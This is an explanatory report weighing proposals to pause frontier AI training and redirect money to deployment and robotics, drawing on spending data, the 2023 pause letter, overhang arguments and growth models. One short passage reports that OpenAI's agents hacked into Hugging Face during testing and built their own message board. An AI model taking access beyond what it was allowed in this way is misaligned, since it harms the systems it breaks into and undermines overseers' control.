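# Pausing frontier AI training to fund deployment and robotics: the arguments for and against

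## What the proposal says and where AI money goes now

The proposal to pause frontier AI training would change what AI companies and their investors spend money on. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, such as the newest models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Companies would stop training models larger or more capable than today's best and spend more on deployment and embodied AI. Deployment means putting finished models to work for users, firms and governments. Embodied AI senses and acts in the physical world through a robot or another machine.

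A person can accept any one of these ideas and reject the others. Someone may want training to stop for safety reasons, for example, but not care about robots. No known text sets out the whole package. A 2023 open letter asked laboratories to pause training and use the systems they already had. *AI 2040*, a plan for the United States and China to slow AI, would limit the production of robots. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic delayed some of their own training. IFP, a Washington think tank, comes closest to proposing the full package. It wants companies to be ready to move computing power and staff from risky AI research into wider use and safety work, but it doesn't include robotics.

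### Training, inference, pause and pacing

Training sets a model's parameters, the many numbers that determine its output. It starts with pre-training on large datasets and goes on to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the process strengthens whatever led to success. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request or do a task. Both need compute, which is computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Developers have improved their models largely by scaling, which means using more compute and data for training.

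In everyday use, "training" covers more than the final run that produces a named model. Before that run, companies pay for experiments at various sizes, for generating artificial data, and for models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024. Their estimates for the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax were 12.3% and 22.6%. The estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars, but even rough figures matter for the wording of a pause, because a ban on final runs alone would leave most research spending untouched. Companies could keep collecting methods and use them all at once when the ban ended. Writers on the subject call this build-up an overhang.

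A pause is a halt to training more capable frontier models, for a fixed or open period, while pacing means slowing the rate at which such models appear, without necessarily stopping. The term "pacing" became popular in July 2026, when over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop the means to "pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers. IFP found the term vague and defined it conditionally. Analysts would first specify which kinds of automated research carry severe risks, and at what threshold. If a company crossed the threshold, the government would encourage it to shift compute and talent towards inference and new applications, or towards research that makes further automation safer. Companies below the threshold would not need to change anything, and IFP accepts that paced progress might still be much faster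 than today's.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, means something similarly mild. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), he wrote in September that the industry must slow the improvement of its models, adding that "progress will still seem fast". Supporters of a pause would not count this as one, since Anthropic released two new variants of Claude on 9 November.

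### Who wants which part

People who want training to stop mostly want more time. *We're not ready*, an essay from an earlier round of this debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that adequate protection would require information security that could take years to build, and breakthroughs in alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) whose timing nobody can predict. Even decades might not be enough. Its author would have liked a global pause, backed by regulation, on all investment in making AI generally more capable than the state of the art and on building more of the hardware, but was less sure about a partial pause. The hardware freeze fits badly with the rest of the proposal because it would limit large-scale deployment, which needs chips.

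The argument for deployment comes in part from businesses that see unused value in the models they already have. PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* gathered several such views after Amodei's call. Maya Mikhailov, who runs Savvi AI, said that most enterprise customers "aren't even using the state-of-the-art models to begin with", and that laboratories would earn more by selling what they have. Chris Selland, a lecturer in entrepreneurship, thought it only made economic sense to push the frontier as fast as the market can absorb it. These are industry opinions with little measurement behind them. PYMNTS does cite an index from Ramp, in which the top 1% of businesses account for the vast majority of model companies' enterprise revenue. That fits Mikhailov's account of light use by most firms, but it also suggests that a laboratory's income depends on a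 few heavy users, who may be the ones that want the newest model.

New models can be cheaper as well as better. Anthropic said its Opus 5.5 cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Tom's Hardware's analysis of the prospectus that Anthropic published before selling shares. A halt on all training would therefore remove one source of falling prices for deployment, while a halt only on more capable models would still let a developer train a cheaper model of equal ability.

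Some backers of embodied AI have a different complaint, that language models are the wrong route, or at least an exhausted one. An Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘Godmother of AI’ and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026), describes researchers who have moved to "world models", which learn how space, objects and forces behave so that a machine can predict the results of its actions. Louis Castricato left a doctorate on language models because he felt the fundamental research was over and only applications remained. Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, two of the best-known scientists in the field, have founded companies to work on world models. Martial Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out that a chatbot cannot pick up a coffee mug, and described embodied AI as roughly what people used to call robotics. In a submission to the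 US government, his university asked for national investment that would include robotics to offset labour shortages (CMU, 2025).

None of the researchers in the AP report asks anyone to stop training language models. They are training large models themselves, and a badly worded pause might cover those too.

### What the companies spend

Most of the visible money passes through Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft and Meta. Their capital spending, which pays for long-lived assets such as servers, buildings and power equipment, came to over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year before (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). The companies expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, and Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027 unless the industry really does pace itself. Not all of this is for AI. About $51 billion of Amazon's $79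 billion in the quarter went to its cloud division.

Training frontier models takes a much smaller share of the total than headlines suggest. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that the five best-resourced developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta) together had under half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest probably served smaller developers, openly available models and systems that choose which posts and ads people see, among other uses.

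The laboratories also divide their own share between research and customers. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic devotes a larger share to research. Tom's Hardware calculated from its prospectus that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving paying customers and at most $640 million on free access. At least $5.93 billion, or two thirds, went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. A year earlier, that share was about half. If the other laboratories resemble these two, frontier research and training used at most a quarter to a third of the world's AI compute, and final training runs used a small fraction of that.

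Robotics has no figures of this quality. The AP report describes venture capitalists' interest in world models but gives no yearly sum. Epoch AI's data collection *The finances of AI* has entries from May to November 2026 on chips, data centres, revenue and financing, but none on robots. This is a gap in the case for the package, because without a yearly total for robotics investment, nobody can say whether moving $10 billion out of training would double the field's budget or barely change it.

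### How much a pause could free

The two laboratories with the best figures are Anthropic and OpenAI. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's compute spending at close to $40 billion a year, based on the pace of the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026. At the research shares given above, two thirds and one half, the two companies together spend a little over $50 billion a year on research and training compute. A pause on all research and training would affect that whole amount, while a pause on final runs only would affect roughly $5–12 billion, using the range Denain and Wu found. Both estimates rely on old or borrowed ratios, and the larger one includes safety research and everyday internal use that few advocates of a pause would want to end.

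Little of the $50 billion a year is cash that a manager could redirect, though the total looks like a lot of money for robots.

Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Stopping a training run in a finished data centre saves only part of that operating cost. Alphabet put about 65% of its third-quarter technical spending into servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and the rest into data centres. It also reported a further $924 billion in future purchase commitments. The data centre owners have little cash left over. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, a tally in the Turkish financial press, reports that the four companies invested $496.7 billion of their $498 billion in cash from operations in the first nine months of 2026. Some are turning to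 investors for more money. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times, reports that Alphabet planned to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion.

The laboratories mostly rent computing capacity, which often gives them no more flexibility than owning it. In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due within a year. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Anthropic can leave its large contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft only if the supplier fails to perform, and the Google and Amazon contracts require minimum payments regardless of use. Of an earlier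 total of at least $518 billion, Anthropic could not cancel about 80% or would owe it regardless of use, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

Two of Anthropic's compute expenses are easier to cut. It can end its deal with SpaceXAI, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, on 90 days' notice once the initial periods expire in early 2027. It also used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as calling this compute significantly more expensive than its long-term supply. Anthropic buys it when demand exceeds the capacity it already has. If a pause freed its research chips to serve customers, Anthropic could perhaps let some of these rentals lapse and save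 cash.

So a pause mostly frees chips, which would help deployment more directly than robotics. Anthropic runs all its compute as one pool and says that customers want more than it can supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for model output appears to be growing much faster than supply worldwide. A company could start moving capacity from research to customers without constructing a new building. Robotics could use spare chips to train control models and run practice in simulation, but it also needs motors, hands, sensors, factories and people to test the robots, which a compute contract doesn't provide.

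A pause might also shrink the pool of capital before anyone could redirect it, because investors are paying partly for models that do not exist yet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that the core business plan is AI that improves AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. But Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was already almost seven times what it spent on serving customers. It is hard to know whether that margin would last without new models to sell, since prices are already falling.

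### What the cases have to settle

Whether to pause depends on more than money. The argument for deployment depends on how much value existing models can yield, and in particular on whether the models or firms' own slowness in using them is holding firms back. The argument for robotics depends on whether a useful robot needs a better frontier model as its planner. If it does, pausing frontier training would slow the robotics work that the savings were meant to fund.

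It is also unclear whether rivals would comply. Epoch AI finds that the best openly available models are about four months behind the closed ones, so a company that stopped alone could lose its lead in about that time. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic as saying that it will slow down only if the whole industry does. Finally, the pause would have to reduce risk. Mayank Kejriwal of the University of Southern California told PYMNTS that the danger has become "operational rather than merely informational", because models can now control machines and carry out tasks lasting days. More deployment and more robots would give models more machines to control.

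## The 2023 open letter: pause training and use what exists

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter combined two parts of the proposal, a halt to training and wider use of existing models. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.

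### The six months and the "AI summer"

FLI wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include every important developer. If companies could not arrange one quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose it. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules for advanced AI, which outside experts would audit. Research would continue, but to make existing systems more accurate, safer and easier to understand.

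FLI argued for using what exists in the last paragraph of the letter. It said that now that people had powerful AI systems, they could enjoy an "AI summer" in which they would "reap the rewards", adapt the systems to benefit everyone and give society time to adjust. FLI gave no estimate of the rewards. It requested funding only for safety research and for public institutions, including some to handle economic and political disruption. It wanted researchers to change what they worked on, but it didn't ask investors to fund deployment, and it didn't mention robots.

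The institute said in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, that the pause would not affect products already on the market. It suggested measuring "more powerful than GPT-4" by the total computation in a training run, so that a rule could apply above a threshold that only a very small number of developers could reach. FLI cited as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted recombinant DNA experiments because of possible hazards agreed on rules for resuming them. Unlike those scientists, the competing companies FLI was asking to pause had not already stopped.

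More than 1,100 people had signed by launch day, according to Fortune (2023), and FLI counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May. The signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the economist Daron Acemoglu, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The list of prominent signatories had three research scientists from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but nobody from OpenAI. Some early names were false, so FLI tightened its checks.

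Some critics accused FLI of putting imagined apocalypses ahead of more immediate problems, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Others thought the signatories were exaggerating what the models could do. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios in *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) that the signatories were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

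A more sympathetic essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence warned that the pause might bind only OpenAI, because no other company might be able to train anything larger than GPT-4 within six months. Rivals would catch up during the pause, and OpenAI might then respond with an even larger training run than it had planned. The author wanted AI development to slow down, but preferred requiring outside auditors to test each new generation of models for dangerous abilities. The author thought the most important pause would come later, when the next model might be able to replace humans entirely.

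### What followed

The companies did not pause. A year later, Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who organised the letter and now runs FLI, wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that they had, if anything, sped up, with vast investments in infrastructure for larger models. Gizmodo's *Remember that letter calling for a pause on AI* (2023) likened the letter to a starting gun, and one of its examples was Amazon's plan to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. People also got much of the "AI summer" without the pause that was supposed to make it safe. Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, observed that companies and consumers had only accelerated their adoption of AI in the six months after the letter.

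The letter may have had more effect on politics. Axios credited it with making it normal to express deep fears about AI, and reported that during this period voters told pollsters they were concerned and the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from technology companies. Aguirre called those commitments "not nearly up to the task". A year after the letter, he listed among the signs of progress a US executive order on sharing safety tests, a declaration by 28 countries at a British summit, and the European Parliament's passage of the EU AI Act. It is hard to tell how much of this the letter caused, because ChatGPT was drawing attention to AI at the same time.

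### FLI's later position

Within six months, Aguirre was talking about "slowing down" rather than a six-month pause. In an interview quoted in The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous AI pause letter*, FLI president Max Tegmark said companies should hold off on building more powerful models until those models could meet agreed safety standards, rather than until a set date. He said the work of agreeing on standards would itself cause a pause.

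Aguirre's anniversary essay came closer to a plan for redirecting money. He saw no reason to think that better healthcare, scientific discovery and productivity required vastly more complex and opaque systems. He wanted investment in "narrow and controllable general-purpose AI systems" aimed at specific global problems, but gave no cost estimate or comparison of results to support this.

In October 2025, FLI organised a 30-word statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and strong public support for building it. According to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, the signatories included Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton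 and the conservative commentator Steve Bannon. The statement was stricter than the 2023 letter because the ban had no end date, but it was looser about training because a company could still build a model somewhat better than today's without aiming at superintelligence.

By August 2026, OpenAI had paused some work on its Astra model. Aguirre told Axios, in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, that a "unilateral temporary pause" would not be enough to keep humans in charge. He said governments should immediately stop the creation of superhuman, autonomous systems and redirect development toward controllable tools that serve people. A month later, in *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) proposed that governments require companies to get a licence before developing a system and again before releasing it. Companies would be liable for harm, and their executives would face criminal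 liability if the harm was significant. Governments would also halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, particularly recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and would bar companies that failed basic safety requirements from their markets.

In 2023 FLI based its limit on the size of a training run, which an inspector can in principle measure. Limits based on control and autonomy would fit the institute's concerns better, but they are harder to test, and a useful robot needs some autonomy. Aguirre's proposed redirection also relies on licences and prohibitions, leaving companies to decide where to spend the money once they are barred from dangerous projects.

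In their July 2026 letter on pacing, employees of the laboratories make a milder request and don't yet ask anyone to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic have both endorsed the letter, according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

### The overhang objection

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, argued in Twitter threads about the 2023 letter that a long pause could end in a sudden jump. A reader quoted and summarised the threads under the Planned Obsolescence essay.

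Barnett identifies two sources of progress, larger training runs and better algorithms. A ban on large runs stops only the first. Chip makers can keep producing chips, and researchers can keep finding cheaper ways to train. Normally a company lacks the hardware to make its training runs a million times larger in a short time, so each new model is a limited step beyond the last. After years of a ban, the hardware might be there. The first new run could be far larger than any before it, and nobody would have studied the models in between. Barnett considers this less safe than steady progress because sudden changes are harder to predict and cope with.

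Suppose that the compute used in the largest training runs normally grows fivefold a year, and call today's largest run 1. Without a pause, the largest run reaches 5 after one year and 25 after two. If developers pause for two years and then return to the trend, it stays at 1 and then jumps straight to 25. They reach the same level on the same date, but they skip the model at 5, which might have shown them what goes wrong.

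If researchers also found ways to make training three times as efficient each year, two years of accumulated improvements in algorithms would multiply the effect of the hardware by nine. The first run after the pause would then be equivalent to 225 of today's runs.

At the same fivefold annual rate, a six-month pause would forgo growth by a factor of about 2.2, less than a normal year's increase. The objection therefore has little force against the six months that FLI asked for in 2023, but much more against an open-ended ban.

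One answer is to lift the ban gradually, for example by raising the permitted size of training runs in stages. Barnett accepts that this could work in theory but calls it very risky. A war might lead the United States to drop the limits all at once to build powerful AI quickly. Fear of a jump could also lead people to keep extending the ban, which would make the eventual jump larger. His argument applies most strongly to a ban that a single government can cancel suddenly.

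Another reply is that a pause would also cut chip purchases and research. Companies buy many of their chips to develop new models, so if they could not train them, they would order fewer chips and investors would provide less money. Research that depends on very large experiments would also slow. If the available hardware only doubled each year during a two-year pause, the jump at the end would be fourfold instead of 25-fold, which is less than one normal year of growth. This reply is stronger for a long pause than a short one, because the laboratories have already signed contracts for much of the capacity they will receive over the next few years.

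Redirecting the money to deployment undermines this reply. A company that stops training and serves more customers still needs chips, largely of the same kind. Anthropic already runs all its compute as one pool. When the pause ends, a company could train a model in a data centre built to answer customers' requests. If deployment kept hardware growing at the old rate, the two-year jump would again be 25-fold.

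A company that took those chips away from customers for one enormous training run would lose revenue, and some sites might be too small or too poorly connected for the run. But a company that expected a decisive lead might accept a few months of lost sales. One proposed remedy is inference-only chips, which can run approved models but are impractical for training new ones. *AI 2040* includes a more drastic remedy, destroying chips if a treaty fails.

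Spending on robotics is safer than spending on deployment in this respect, because motors, mechanical hands and assembly lines can't be used to train a language model. However, the data centres that train robot control models would add to the stock of reusable chips.

Barnett also worried that a pause would shrink OpenAI's lead. He thought a single clear leader was safer than several close rivals, because a leader could slow down without falling behind when its models became dangerous. FLI had replied to a similar concern that six months was too short for others to catch up. That reply is weaker now, since Epoch AI estimates that the best openly available models are only about four months behind the closed ones.

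Whatever people learn during the pause would still count in its favour. Planned Obsolescence argued that GPT-4 was finally powerful enough for useful experiments on how models deceive, what they can do and how to change their behaviour, and expected a lot of progress from five years of such work. In the example above, researchers would get two years to study the model at 1 but lose the chance to study the one at 5. The better choice depends on how well lessons from weaker models carry over to stronger ones.

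Events in 2026 partly support both sides. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face during testing and built their own message board. Current models clearly leave researchers plenty to investigate. But the laboratories hadn't expected this behaviour, and years of studying GPT-4 alone might not have revealed it.

### Would a pause speed up the search for other algorithms?

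Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks a pause on large language models could bring dangerous AI closer. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), he wrote that he expects AI to change the world radically at some point but doubts that language models will do it. He considers a pause on unprecedentedly large training runs probably good if such AI will look much like today's language models, but probably counterproductive if it needs quite different algorithms.

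In the second case, researchers are missing an idea. Byrnes believes that the scale of GPT-4, or much less, would be plenty for transformative AI given better algorithms. He points to the human brain, which he estimates performs fewer operations per second than one good AI chip can. A limit on the size of training runs would do little to stop someone with the right idea. It might even help them, since he thinks scaling currently draws some effort away from algorithms.

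Byrnes also gave reasons why a pause might slow algorithmic progress. AI assistants for programming and research would be worse than without one. Some discoveries may require many training runs at GPT-4's size or above. Companies would also have less profit to reinvest in research. But large training runs may distract researchers from new ideas. A pause would also make it cheaper to reach the cutting edge, so a wider range of companies and researchers could compete there on the quality of their algorithms. On balance he expected more algorithmic progress under a pause, though he wasn't very confident.

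In 2023 he gave the assistants little weight, grouping them with ordinary programming tools. That view is harder to defend now. The employees who signed the July letter wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If so, preventing better models would hold back a major source of new algorithms, which strengthens the case that a pause slows the search for them. But a company could still use the chips freed from training to run many more copies of existing models on research. A limit on training runs wouldn't prevent that, though the halt to recursive self-improvement that Aguirre wants might.

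Byrnes still basically stood by the essay in June 2026, except for the word "plateau". He compared language models to chess engines, which improve every couple of years but still aren't going to take over the world. Language models might likewise keep improving at some things and remain bad at others that matter more.

Byrnes's argument makes the robotics part of the package look less safe. Moving money from language models to embodied AI would fund some of the search for alternatives that worries him, including Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun's work on world models. He doubts that an AI needs a physical robot body to threaten humanity, but thinks practice in a virtual body might help during training.

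### The case against scale itself

Some researchers also object to scaling without predicting catastrophe. In *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2024) accept that scale is sometimes useful but think the field pays far too much attention to it. They found that performance levelled off as models grew on benchmarks for tasks such as outlining organs in medical images, detecting objects and making predictions from tables. Performance varied as much among models of similar size as among models of different sizes.

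Many useful applications need only small or simple models. A model of about one gigabyte does well on medical images. For predicting seizures after epilepsy surgery, a study cited in the letter found no difference between deep learning and logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method. The letter's robotics example is a machine that learned household tasks, such as serving dishes, with human help. It used a vision network from 2016 with 11 million parameters, which takes up 22 megabytes. The travel company Booking.com found that, past a certain point, better model performance stopped adding business value.

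This evidence supports Aguirre's claim that many benefits don't require giant models, at least for tasks that somebody can define precisely. It is less relevant to the agents companies now sell that write software or work on open-ended problems for days. The benchmarks did not cover these agents, and a small model that reads scans well cannot replace them.

Varoquaux and colleagues want their fellow researchers to value work on small systems, to report how much computing and energy their experiments use, and to stop demanding more expensive experiments when they review papers. They do not ask for a pause. They also worry that large models concentrate power in the few companies that can afford them. When they wrote, the number of parameters in large models was doubling every five months.

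Their energy figures suggest that deployment may not use fewer resources than training. They calculated, from estimates of the energy per request and ChatGPT's 10 million daily users, that within a few weeks of launch, running a popular model has used more energy than training it did. Efficiency gains may not help, because cheaper computing tends to increase demand. General-purpose models also use more energy per request than models built for one task.

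The deployment they favour would therefore use small, specialised models on widely available hardware, which is quite different from selling today's frontier models to more people. It would also leave fewer large data centres for anyone to turn back to training when a pause ended.

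## How much growth existing models could deliver

The economic argument for a pause assumes that firms can get most of the near-term benefit of AI from models they already have. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, compares two simulated economies that help to test this assumption. In "Tool World", AI only assists people. In "Agent World", AI can replace workers and researchers completely, and firms can run more copies of it as they buy more computing power. Between 2025 and 2045, Agent World grew an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World. The median difference was 2.6 points, because some runs with explosive growth pulled up the average.

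### How the growth model works

In Sytsma's model, output depends on capital, labour and technology:

Y = K^0.35 × (A × L)^0.65

Y is output, K is capital such as buildings and machines, A is the level of technology and L is labour. L counts only human workers in Tool World, but in Agent World it also includes AI agents, each of which does the work of one to ten people. Doubling labour by adding agents, with the same capital and technology, would raise output by about 57%. This isn't possible in Tool World, where the workforce grows only as fast as the population, by 0.5–0.7% a year.

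New ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, so an economy needs more and more researchers to keep technology improving at the same pace. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10–90% more productive. In Agent World, agents also do research on their own, and each produces as many ideas as 1 to 20 people.

The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware firms own. Sytsma assumes that the economy spends between 0.3% and 10% of its output on this hardware each year, and that its price falls by 15% a year until it reaches 1% of its 2025 level. In Sytsma's model, agents can also help produce more agents from some date between 2026 and 2030, so their numbers can grow faster than the hardware.

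Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values from these ranges. Some inputs, such as capital's share of output, have decades of data behind them. The gap depends most on the number of agents that a given amount of hardware can support. The top of his range for that input is 1,000 times the bottom, and he labels it "highly speculative".

Growth averaged 1.8% a year without AI, 2.0% in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World. In about 2% of runs, Tool World grew slightly faster than Agent World, whose agents were inefficient and short of hardware in those runs. By 2045, Agent World's economy was on average 3.6 times as large as Tool World's. In the typical run, it grew 2.6 percentage points a year faster, which over 20 years would make it only about 65% larger. The average is higher because growth exploded in some runs.

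In the fastest-growing runs, agents made up at least 90% of researchers, and the gap reached 25 points or more by 2045. In runs where agents made up less than a quarter of researchers, growth barely improved. Much of the possible gain therefore depends on AI doing almost all research, presumably including research on AI itself. Aguirre and others who want to stop recursive self-improvement would deliberately give up this part of the growth.

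### What a three-year pause would cost

A gap of 3.8 points a year compounds to about 12% over three years, and a gap of 2.6 points to about 8%. US output would then be roughly $3 trillion or $2 trillion a year lower, respectively, by the end of the three years. Neither figure is a good estimate of what a three-year pause would cost.

In most runs, Agent World took 10–15 years to pull ahead. A three-year pause starting now would therefore sacrifice little growth while it lasted. Its main drawback would be to delay the faster growth of later decades.

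Sytsma also designed the two economies as outer limits rather than predictions. Agent World assumes that agents are safe, do what people want and work well wherever firms use them. He also assumes that workers who lose their jobs move smoothly into other parts of the economy, and he doesn't model energy shortages explicitly. If developers could already build such agents safely, there would be much less reason to pause.

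Tool World isn't a good model of a paused economy either. It has no AI that works independently, but a pause would leave today's agents in use, and some can already carry out tasks lasting days. AI also raises output in Tool World only by helping researchers, which leaves out most of what supporters of deployment hope for. If a chatbot helps an accountant finish a report in half the time, output doesn't rise in Sytsma's equations. This may partly explain why Tool World grows only 0.2 percentage points a year faster than an economy without AI.

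His estimate of the value of time comes closer to measuring the cost of a pause. He calculated the value of agents being able to start multiplying one year sooner. Counting output up to 2045 and discounting future output by 8% a year, the median answer was 60% of a year's GDP, with 20% near the bottom of the range and 380% near the top. If a three-year pause delayed that date by three years, simply multiplying the median would put the cost at 1.8 years of GDP.

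That estimate is probably too high because Sytsma's formula moves the whole economy a year ahead, including growth that would have happened without advanced AI. The formula would still give about 20% for an economy that grew at a steady 2%. Excluding that growth, the median cost of three years' delay falls to roughly 1.2 years of GDP.

Sytsma also calculated that giving up Agent World until 2045 would be justified if the benefits he left out, such as safety, were worth at least 1.2 years of GDP to a very cautious planner, or 2.8 years to one who hardly minds risk. The figure is lower for the cautious planner because the rare runs with explosive growth count for less. Sytsma thinks the benefits could easily exceed these amounts if Tool World prevents a catastrophe such as human extinction.

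He then combined two results that rest on different assumptions. The estimate that each month of delay costs about 5% of GDP comes from the median run, while the 1.2 years of GDP comes from the cautious planner, who worries mainly about bad outcomes and would put a lower cost on each month. Combining them implies that a two-year delay would cost as much as having no agents at all before 2045, which can't be right.

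The amount of growth lost to a pause also depends on what happens to hardware in the meantime. In Sytsma's model, more hardware means more agents. If companies kept building data centres to serve customers during the pause, they could run more agents as soon as it ended, and the economy would recover some of the lost growth. This is the same hardware overhang that Barnett considers dangerous.

### Running more copies of the same model

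Sytsma treats computing hardware as a single stock, so his model can't show what happens when training stops and inference continues. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, separates training compute from inference compute. Together, they determine what share of tasks AI can do and how much AI labour is available to do them. A pause would hold down spending on training and leave firms free to spend more on inference.

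Running more copies of a model helps only with tasks it can already do. Suppose a model can instantly do 30% of the work in a job, but none of the rest. The other 70% takes as long as before, so each worker's output can rise by at most 43%, however many copies run. Output can rise further only if AI can do more of the job. A better model might make that possible, but so might better software around an existing one.

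GATE allows for bottlenecks of this sort, and users can change its assumptions in an online simulator. It still makes some large simplifications. A single planner decides all investment to maximise consumption over time, so the model doesn't show how competing companies would respond to a pause. It also leaves out shortages of training data and productivity growth unrelated to AI.

### An estimate for models that stop improving

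Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) tries to measure the direct help to workers that Tool World leaves out. Claude estimated how long each task in a sample of 100,000 real conversations would take with and without its help. By these estimates, the average task would take a person about 90 minutes alone, and Claude cut the time by about 80%. The saving was 90% for healthcare assistance and 56% for hardware problems.

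From these savings, Anthropic calculated that current models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth for a decade, which would double the growth rate since 2019. The calculation assumes that the whole economy adopts AI, and that the models' abilities and workers' skills stay the same for ten years, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says AI Could Nearly Double US Productivity Growth*. Anthropic expects models to improve and made the second assumption for simplicity, but it also describes a long pause quite well.

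The estimate has obvious weaknesses. It relies on Claude's assessment of its own usefulness, and Anthropic, which produced the estimate, sells Claude. People also tend to use chatbots for tasks they expect them to handle well. And Anthropic couldn't count the time users spent outside the conversation, such as checking the answers.

Anthropic later cut the estimate by about half to account for tasks that Claude fails, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. When customers' own software sent requests to Claude through an API, Claude succeeded at about 60% of tasks that would take under an hour, but only about 45% of those that would take over five hours.

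Failures can erase much of the time AI saves. If AI shortens a 90-minute task to 18 minutes but fails 40% of the time, and each failure means the worker loses those 18 minutes and then does the whole task by hand, the average time is 54 minutes. The saving falls from 80% to 40%, not counting time spent checking for mistakes. With a 20% failure rate, the saving would be 60%.

The table shows how the annual figures compound over three years.

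| Comparison | Extra growth per year | Extra output after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Sytsma: Agent World against Tool World, average | 3.8 points | about 12% |
| Sytsma: Agent World against Tool World, median | 2.6 points | about 8% |
| Sytsma: Tool World against no AI | 0.2 points | about 0.6% |
| Anthropic: current models, first estimate | 1.8 points | about 5.5% |
| Anthropic: current models, after counting failures | about 0.9 points | about 2.7% |

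Anthropic's lower estimate, 0.9 points a year, is more than four times the 0.2 points Sytsma finds for Tool World. The comparison is rough, since Anthropic's figures are for output per worker and Sytsma's are for the whole economy. But the difference is large enough to change the argument, because 0.2 points a year would hardly make up for any lost progress, while 0.9 points might justify a pause of several years.

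Other forecasts don't narrow the range much. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* collects estimates of how far AI could raise GDP. They include ten-year gains of 0.9–1.6% in the United States from the economist Daron Acemoglu, 7% worldwide from Goldman Sachs, and 20–45% in the United States from a Bank for International Settlements paper. These estimates all assume that AI can only partly replace human labour. The White House also cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which AI can do every human task and the economy grows by 45% a year.

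The chapter also calculates that AI-related investment added 1.3%, at an annual rate, to US GDP in the first half of 2025, and treats this as a reason to doubt the lowest forecasts. That seems mistaken, because the 1.3% measures spending on data centres, equipment and the like, whether or not the models raise productivity. The figure still matters for a pause, because if companies stopped buying chips, measured growth would fall at once, while any gains from better use of existing models would take time to appear.

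### How much of the gain belongs to the pause

Existing models would keep spreading through the economy even if frontier training continued, so the proposal would add only the adoption that its redirected money brings about.

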